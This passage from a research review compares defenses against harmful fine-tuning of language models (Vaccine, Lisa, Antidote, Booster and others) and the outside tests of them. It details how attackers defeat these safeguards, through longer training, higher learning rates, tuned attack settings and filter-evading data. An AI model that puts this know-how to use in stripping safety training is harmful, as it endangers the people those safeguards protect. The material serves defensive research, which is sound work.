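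On an easy task, a provider can use a stronger penalty without losing much accuracy. Raising *ρ* from 1 to 10 on SST2 lowered the harmful score from 40.9 to 36.3 and reduced accuracy by 0.6 points.

Vaccine and Lisa work well together because Vaccine lowers the score on clean customer data and Lisa limits how much it rises as *p* increases. On clean data, Vaccine scored 26.6, compared with 34.6 for SFT, but its score rose to 53.5 at *p* = 0.2. With Lisa added, the scores were 27.9 on clean data and 36.2 at *p* = 0.2.

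### Lisa compared with a filter

Huang and colleagues also compared Lisa with the moderation filter on uploads whose harmful ratio ranged from 0.1 to 1. The average harmful score was 45.92 with no defense, 39.92 with Lisa, 39.08 with the filter and 34.18 with both.

The filter therefore did about as well as Lisa on average. It was about two points better at *p* = 0.1 and about two points worse at *p* = 0.8. With both defenses, the score stayed between 33.7 and 35.5 at every ratio, close to the aligned model's starting level.

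The comparison probably favors the filter, because it uses the same moderation model that grades the final answers and so removes the kind of text that would later count against the fine-tuned model. The filter probably also benefited because the harmful examples were undisguised.

### Higher learning rates weaken Lisa

Lisa protected the model much less in the 2024 preprint of *Antidote*, where Huang and colleagues used a higher learning rate of 0.0001. On SST2 with *p* = 0.2, the harmful score was 79.4 with SFT, 81.5 with Vaccine and 68.2 with Lisa. Larger steps can overcome the resistance that Vaccine builds before fine-tuning, and can move the weights further from the aligned model despite Lisa's penalty.

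Huang and colleagues argue that providers can't solve this by keeping the learning rate low, because some tasks need a higher one. Their results on GSM8K give the harmful score first and accuracy second:

| Learning rate | SFT | Vaccine | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 52.8 / 4.3% | 46.5 / 1.8% | 52.3 / 4.0% |
| 0.000001 | 70.3 / 14.0% | 66.0 / 10.9% | 55.0 / 5.7% |
| 0.00001 | 80.1 / 23.1% | 79.4 / 25.5% | 64.4 / 13.6% |
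| 0.0001 | 77.8 / 21.9% | 80.6 / 24.2% | 73.2 / 21.9% |
| 0.001 | 79.8 / 23.3% | 77.5 / 25.8% | 77.3 / 24.7% |

Very low learning rates keep the harmful score down, but the model learns little mathematics. For SFT, rates above 0.00001 didn't improve accuracy. Lisa, however, matched the baseline's accuracy only at 0.0001, where its harmful score was less than five points below the baseline's.

The number of epochs had a similar effect. After five epochs, Lisa had a harmful score of 54.8 but solved only 4.5% of the problems. After ten, it solved 21.7%, but its harmful score rose to 71.5. Lisa had delayed learning from both the harmful and the useful examples.

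Lisa might have done better in this comparison with different settings. With 1,000 examples from SST2, it reached only 33.7% accuracy, compared with 91.3% in its own paper, which used a tenth of the learning rate and half the harmful ratio. A higher learning rate normally makes a model learn more, so the penalty may have been too strong.

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes another penalty for the fine-tuning stage. Language models often direct a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, called an attention sink. Surgery penalizes the parts of the model that attend more to this token when processing harmful answers than when processing refusals. In tests of Llama3-8B on GSM8K, the average harmful score was 8.42 with Surgery, 13.88 with Lisa and 23.10 with SFT. When the provider trains the whole model instead of an adapter, Surgery needed 5 GB more memory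 than SFT, while Lisa needed 51 GB more. But Surgery is sensitive to the learning rate. At ten times the default rate, its harmful score rose from 8.9 to 23.3, although that rate was too high to be useful because accuracy fell to 6.2% with Surgery and 8.7% with SFT.

### How Antidote removes weights

Antidote avoids having to control the customer's training by waiting until it is over. The provider then repairs the model in a single pass:

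1. It runs harmful examples, 2,000 by default, through the fine-tuned model and records the inputs that reach each weight.
2. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the norm (the overall magnitude) of its inputs, and averages the result over the examples.
3. It sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. The mask ratio, *α*, is the share of weights it removes.

For a weight *w*ⱼ with inputs *X*ⱼ, the score on one example is |*w*ⱼ| × ‖*X*ⱼ‖. A weight of 0.5 whose inputs have a norm of 4 scores 2.0. A weight of 1.5 whose inputs have a norm of 1 scores 1.5, so Antidote removes the 0.5 weight first.

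The scoring rule comes from Wanda, a method for compressing language models. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores because they contribute least to the model's output. Antidote instead removes the weights with the highest scores on harmful data, on the theory that they matter most for producing harmful answers. The repair takes about two and a half minutes and uses less memory than the fine-tuning.

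These are the harmful scores on SST2 at a learning rate of 0.0001:

| Harmful ratio | SFT | Lisa | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 52.9 |
| 0.05 | 76.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| 0.1 | 79.0 | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| 0.2 | 79.4 | 68.2 | 64.6 |
| 0.5 | 80.2 | 72.1 | 64.5 |

At the default *p* = 0.2, harmful data raised the baseline's harmful score by about 27 points, and Antidote removed about 15 of them. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. Antidote did no better than Lisa with 5% harmful data, but its harmful score rose much less than Lisa's as the ratio increased. Antidote worked better on Gemma-7B, where it lowered the harmful score from 80.9 to 59.4.

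The accuracy loss was much larger on GSM8K. Antidote lowered the harmful score from 77.8 to 65.3, but accuracy fell from 21.9% to 16.1%, a loss of about a quarter of the correct answers. As the learning rate rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, Antidote's harmful score stayed between 65.3 and 68.8, while Lisa's rose from 64.4 to 77.3. Part of that difference comes from how much of the task each model learned. Among runs with similar accuracy, Antidote still looks safer, but by a modest margin. It scored 68.8 with 20.4% accuracy at the highest learning rate, while Lisa scored 73.2 with 21.9% accuracy at 0.0001.

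The mask ratio lets the provider trade accuracy for safety:

| Mask ratio | Harmful score | Accuracy on SST2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.6 | 94.95% |
| 0.05 | 68.7 | 94.50% |
| 0.1 | 64.6 | 93.35% |
| 0.15 | 58.9 | 91.06% |
| 0.25 | 57.0 | 80.05% |

Raising the ratio from 0.15 to 0.25 lowers accuracy by 11 points and the harmful score by only two. The default ratio in the preprint is 0.2, but the main result of 64.6 matches the run at 0.1. For GSM8K, Huang and colleagues used a smaller ratio of 0.05, and the model still lost a quarter of its accuracy.

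### Does Antidote find harmful weights?

Huang and colleagues say in a plain-language summary for ICML that Antidote finds "a few harmful parameters" and sets them to zero. If that is how it works, the data used to score the weights should matter a lot.

The number of harmful examples made little difference in the experiments. With none, the scoring rule reduces to the size of each weight, and pruning by size gave a harmful score of 72.1. Five examples lowered the score to 70.6, and 1,000 lowered it to 69.3. Using 5,000 brought no further improvement. If the undefended model scored 79.4, as in the main experiments, pruning by size alone accounts for about seven of the ten points that Antidote removed in this test.

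Huang and colleagues also tried scoring the weights on the customer's harmless examples. Averaged over four harmful ratios, the harmful score was 68.48, compared with 67.35 when they used harmful data. Harmful data gave the lower score at all four ratios, by at most two points, so it may help slightly. They conclude that the harmful dataset is necessary, but a provider could probably do nearly as well without it.

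As further evidence for their explanation, Huang and colleagues report that pruning reduced harmful embedding drift, which they take to mean that it recovers the lost safety training. But pruning would also reduce the drift if it undid part of the fine-tuning, including the useful learning. That would account for the loss of accuracy on GSM8K too. Removing the same share of weights at random would help distinguish these explanations.

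*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repairs the fine-tuned model by adding a perturbation to its weights instead of deleting some of them. Even random perturbations lower the harmful score, but they also reduce accuracy, so Panacea computes one meant to preserve accuracy on the customer's task.

### Combining Antidote with the other defenses

A provider can apply Antidote after Vaccine, Lisa or both. These are averages on SST2 over harmful ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5:

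| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote | 63.43 | 92.74 |
| Vaccine, then Antidote | 60.97 | 92.93 |
| Lisa, then Antidote | 61.20 | 92.01 |
| Vaccine, Lisa, then Antidote | 62.67 | 92.74 |

Huang and colleagues recommend adding Vaccine, but not Lisa, to Antidote. However, Antidote with Vaccine and Antidote with Lisa differ by only 0.23 points in harmful score and 0.92 in accuracy, which is too little to support a preference. Using all three defenses was no better than using two, and no combination improved on Antidote alone by more than 2.5 points. In the Lisa experiments, which used a lower learning rate, adding Lisa to Vaccine reduced the average harmful score by 14 points.

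## How the defenses fare in outside tests

Most of the results so far come from the people who designed the defenses. In 2026, researchers elsewhere tested some of the same methods in four papers. They used the hosted setting from the Georgia Tech papers and an open-weight setting, in which an attacker has the defended model and can train it on purely harmful data. Booster and Lisa held up fairly well in the hosted setting, but Vaccine did not. In the open-weight setting, Booster and Vaccine lost most of their protection.

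### Repeating the original experiments

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a benchmark for attacks on open-weight models, and re-implemented seven defenses, including T-Vaccine and Booster. They first checked that their versions worked. For T-Vaccine, they repeated the experiment on Llama2-7B with 10% harmful data and got a harmful score of 7%, compared with the 14.97% that Liu and colleagues had published, and an accuracy of 91.2%, close to the published 92.4%. Most of their code came from the original project, so this confirms that the published code works but is not a fully independent replication.

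An outside test of Booster used the algorithm from the original paper and StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful prompts from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are. After a fine-tuning attack, Llama2-7B scored 0.18 without Booster and 0.03 with it.

A group led from Monash University ran a broader test in the hosted setting. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, and Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, each compared a new defense of their own with Vaccine, Lisa and Booster. The two papers share several authors and report identical Llama2-7B figures for the older methods, so they count as one test. The uploads contained 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, and training lasted 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. AlpacaEval was the exception, with 700 examples and 100 epochs. These are the harmful scores,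 averaged over three runs except on AlpacaEval:

| Model and task | SFT baseline | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, SST2 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 22.9 | 14.3 |
| Llama2-7B, AGNEWS | 34.6 | 39.7 | 20.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama2-7B, GSM8K | 23.9 | 23.6 | 5.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama2-7B, AlpacaEval | 39.5 | 55.9 | 11.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, SST2 | 40.8 | 51.7 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
| Gemma2-9B, AGNEWS | 39.9 | 51.6 | 33.3 | 19.2 |
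| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | 32.1 | 38.2 | 13.0 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, SST2 | 33.9 | 29.8 | 18.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, AGNEWS | 31.0 | 28.7 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 14.5 | 18.2 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Lisa and Booster beat the baseline in all ten rows. On SST2 with Llama2-7B, Booster produced 61% fewer unsafe answers than the baseline, and Lisa produced 37% fewer. The corresponding figures in the Booster paper, also with 20% harmful data, were 59% and 37%.

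That agreement matters because the harmful examples in earlier work overlapped between safety training, the attack and the final test. Nguyen and colleagues, who point out this flaw, built three separate sets and found that Booster and Lisa still had an advantage.

Vaccine did worse than no defense in seven of the ten rows, but it helped when there was little harmful data. On GSM8K with Llama2-7B, it lowered the harmful score from 10.7 to 7.2 at a harmful ratio of *p* = 0.05. At *p* = 0.25, it scored 29.3, above the baseline of 27.9. Huang and colleagues' own results for Vaccine also weakened as the harmful ratio rose.

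The effects on accuracy also match the earlier results. On GSM8K, Lisa reduced Llama2-7B's accuracy from 10.9% to 9.2%, while Booster raised it to 16.3%. Booster also worked on Qwen3-4B, a newer model, where it lowered the harmful score on SST2 from 17.5 to 4.0. It made little difference on GSM8K, where the harmful score was 6.9 with Booster and 7.8 without it.

### The newer rivals

Both of the Monash group's new methods build on an idea close to Booster's. Nguyen and colleagues note that the update rule for Antibody's alignment stage reduces to Booster's if the penalty weight is constant. Antibody also defends the model during the customer's training. For each example, the provider compares how likely the model is to give the uploaded answer with how likely it is to give a standard refusal, and gives the example less weight in the update if a refusal is relatively likely.

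On GSM8K with Llama2-7B, Antibody had a harmful score of 1.2, compared with 9.1 for Booster and 5.9 for Lisa. Most of that advantage seems to depend on the second stage. With only the Booster-like penalty, the score was 13.0. Weighting the customer's examples lowered it to 4.4, and training the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful step lowered it further to 1.2. On AlpacaEval, however, Antibody's harmful score was 24.2, about twice Lisa's.

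The other method, BECON, acts only during alignment. It combines a penalty like Booster's with a second penalty that makes the harmful loss bend sharply in some directions and very slightly in others. This uneven curvature can slow training. BECON scored 3.7 on GSM8K with Llama2-7B and beat Booster in eight of the nine comparisons across SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K.

These comparisons come from researchers presenting competing methods. They had more reason to find good settings for their own defense than for the older ones, so the new methods' lead may be exaggerated.

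### Longer training and higher learning rates

Nguyen and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker controls the training. They fine-tuned defended copies of Llama2-7B on purely harmful data and varied the number of epochs:

| Epochs | Vaccine | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 30.0 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| 75 | 56.9 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
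| 100 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 52.5 |

All three defenses appeared to work almost perfectly after five epochs of training, but more epochs raised the harmful score. A higher learning rate had much the same effect. With five epochs of training, a fivefold increase in the learning rate raised the harmful score from 1.6 to 35.6 with Vaccine and from 1.4 to 34.5 with Booster.

BECON's advantage over Booster in the hosted setting disappeared here. Booster scored lower than BECON at every point from ten epochs onward, although the differences were small and came from single runs. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the 20-epoch test with another defense, RepNoise, its score ranged from 15.7 to 44.4 across three runs. Chance might therefore explain the gap between Vaccine and Booster, but it is unlikely to explain a 50-point rise in both.

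This experiment had no undefended model for comparison, so it shows when the protection wears off but not how much time the defenses gained. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) included that comparison in *A Few Steps Further*. They applied six defenses, among them Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP, to four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then trained each model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT at 21 points during training.

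All 72 defended runs ended with a higher harmfulness score than they started with, by 0.372 on average. At the highest learning rate, the attack made Llama-2 with Vaccine both more harmful and more capable. Its harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its score on general knowledge and reasoning questions rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

The defenses did worse on Llama-3.1. At the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model. That suggests the defenses often did little to delay the rise.

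The count of 72 out of 72 includes increases as small as 0.022, so it is less impressive than it sounds. One defense from another group, VAA, kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 against 0.664 for the undefended one.

CTRAP is designed to make a model's general ability collapse under harmful fine-tuning, but on Zephyr the damage was limited. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, leaving the attacker with a harmful model that was still usable.

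### Why resistance wears off

Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defense prepares the model for a limited attack and doesn't guarantee protection beyond that limit. Vaccine prepares the model for shifts of a fixed size, and Booster simulates only one harmful step. Enough steps move the weights outside the region where those preparations apply, and harmful training becomes effective again.

Nguyen and colleagues' theory for BECON leads to a similar conclusion. Let the gap be the difference between the current harmful loss and its lowest possible value, so that a large gap means the attacker still has far to go. For a range of learning rates, they prove that:

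gap after *t* + 1 steps ≥ (1 − 1/*κ*)^(3(*t* + 1)) × starting gap − *R*

Here *κ*, the condition number, is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. *R* grows with the learning rate and with the size of the harmful gradients during training. A defense can therefore slow the attacker by increasing *κ* and by keeping those gradients small. Booster's penalty is also meant to keep them small.

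But the guarantee weakens as training continues. If *κ* is 1,000, the factor in front of the starting gap is about 0.74 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 1,000. A higher learning rate also weakens it by increasing *R*.

The theorem covers a simpler case than the experiments because it assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent. A language model's loss is not bowl-shaped, and the attacks used AdamW, which adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients, so a small harmful gradient does not guarantee a small step. Zloczower and colleagues' results fit their explanation but do not prove it, because the team measured harmfulness and capability rather than whether each model had left its protected region.

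### Attacks tuned to each model

Attackers have options besides longer training. Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks, including harmful fine-tuning with and without LoRA, training in another language and training on harmless text. For nearly every combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, by no more than 10%. This rule excludes attacks that make a model compliant but too damaged to be useful.

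One outside evaluation applied the defenses to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with the settings from the original papers. Without a defense, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.85 across the malicious attacks. With Booster, the average was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both that model and Qwen3-8B. With T-Vaccine, the Llama models still averaged at least 0.70.

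T-Vaccine also severely damaged the Llama models before any attack. Their MMLU-Pro scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. Each question has ten possible answers, so guessing would score about 0.10. The defended Llama-3-8B-Instruct often copied an example from the prompt, stopped before answering or refused harmless questions. Some of T-Vaccine's apparent safety benefit may reflect this damage, because StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague and unconvincing answers.

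Liu and colleagues would not have seen the problem, because they measured accuracy on the customer's task after fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues suggest that T-Vaccine may not be meant to preserve general ability before fine-tuning. T-Vaccine's shifts may not be the cause of the damage. Ordinary SFT on the data used for another defense, CTRL, did damage similar to CTRL's. A comparable test for T-Vaccine would show whether the method or the underlying safety training is responsible.

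Booster did less damage, but with its default settings it still lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.14, nearly a third of the undefended model's score. Huang and colleagues had found almost no decline when they tested Gemma2-9B on school mathematics.

### Does better tuning help?

Default settings chosen for one model may not suit another, so Hossain and colleagues also tuned Booster for each model. They used a much weaker attack for this tuning, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. At the benchmark's usual batch size of 16, that is at most about 20 harmful examples, or about 1% of the harmful training in the main Booster experiments.

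With tuned settings, Booster lowered the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuning also reduced the loss on MMLU-Pro for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.14 to 0.08. But every version scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength LoRA attack.

Poor tuning therefore explains some of Booster's failures against weak attacks, but not its failure against strong ones. The result on Llama-3-8B also shows that a small number of harmful examples can do considerable damage if the attacker chooses the other settings well.

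### What the open-weight tests mean for a provider

The Georgia Tech methods assume that the provider controls the training, and most of the failures above come from tests that drop this assumption. A customer who can only upload data cannot choose 100 epochs, raise the learning rate, or try 40 settings and keep the worst result. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that some of the defenses were built for fine-tuning services, and Hossain and colleagues that several were designed for weaker attackers.

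Zloczower and colleagues borrow from earlier work on adversarial attacks the principle that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. This is a good argument against relying on these defenses when releasing weights, but a weaker one for a hosted model, where the provider sets the number of fine-tuning steps.

But the provider does not choose those settings freely. Some tasks need long training or a high learning rate, as Huang and colleagues argued when they introduced Antidote. In the AlpacaEval test, the provider controlled the training and only 20% of the upload was harmful, yet after 100 epochs Booster scored 36.9 against a baseline of 39.5. Nguyen and colleagues also varied the number of epochs and the learning rate in the hosted setting, using GSM8K, and Booster's harmful score rose sharply with both. Booster's weakness against long training is therefore a problem for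 hosted models too, even if the open-weight tests exaggerate how often a provider would encounter it.

Filtering the upload isn't enough either, because attackers can evade moderation filters. Huang and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an attack called Virus, which Nguyen and colleagues cite.

Some results from the same hosted experiments are encouraging for providers. Antibody's harmful score stayed below 10 even after 100 epochs of training on GSM8K and rose substantially only when the learning rate reached 0.0001. Lisa had the lowest harmful score on AlpacaEval. Both methods act during the customer's training, so a developer who releases open weights cannot apply them. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a defense applied only during alignment may not work under every training configuration.

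That is a reason to combine stages rather than abandon the alignment stage. Hossain and colleagues focus on alignment-stage defenses because only these, of the three kinds, can protect both hosted and open-weight models. A provider that might release its weights or have them stolen can't count on Lisa or Antidote to protect those copies from further training.

### What remains untested

Because of this difference in settings, the outside tests also don't cover the defenses equally. TamperBench and *A Few Steps Further* leave out Lisa and Antidote because an attacker who holds the weights would skip them. The Monash group tested Lisa, but neither of its main comparisons includes Antidote. These tests therefore don't settle the doubts that Huang and colleagues' own experiments left about whether Antidote really finds harmful weights.

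The outside tests only partly address the concern that the defender and the attacker draw on the same kind of harmful data. The Monash comparisons and *A Few Steps Further* took their attack data from BeaverTails. Nguyen and colleagues tried a different harmful dataset, and BECON still lowered the harmful score on SST2 from 15.8 to 2.7, but they did not run the older defenses in that experiment. TamperBench also used a different dataset for its attacks, but it changed so much else that its results can't show how much the data mattered.

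The tests also cover a narrow range of models and training methods. The largest defended model had nine billion weights. Hossain and colleagues found undefended models of 32 and 70 billion weights about as easy to compromise as the smaller ones, but they did not test the defenses at that size. The fine-tuning attacks all used supervised training, so they don't show how the defenses would fare if a provider offered reinforcement learning. The hosted tests simulated a provider on research hardware rather than using a commercial fine-tuning service, where filters and other safeguards would operate alongside the defense.
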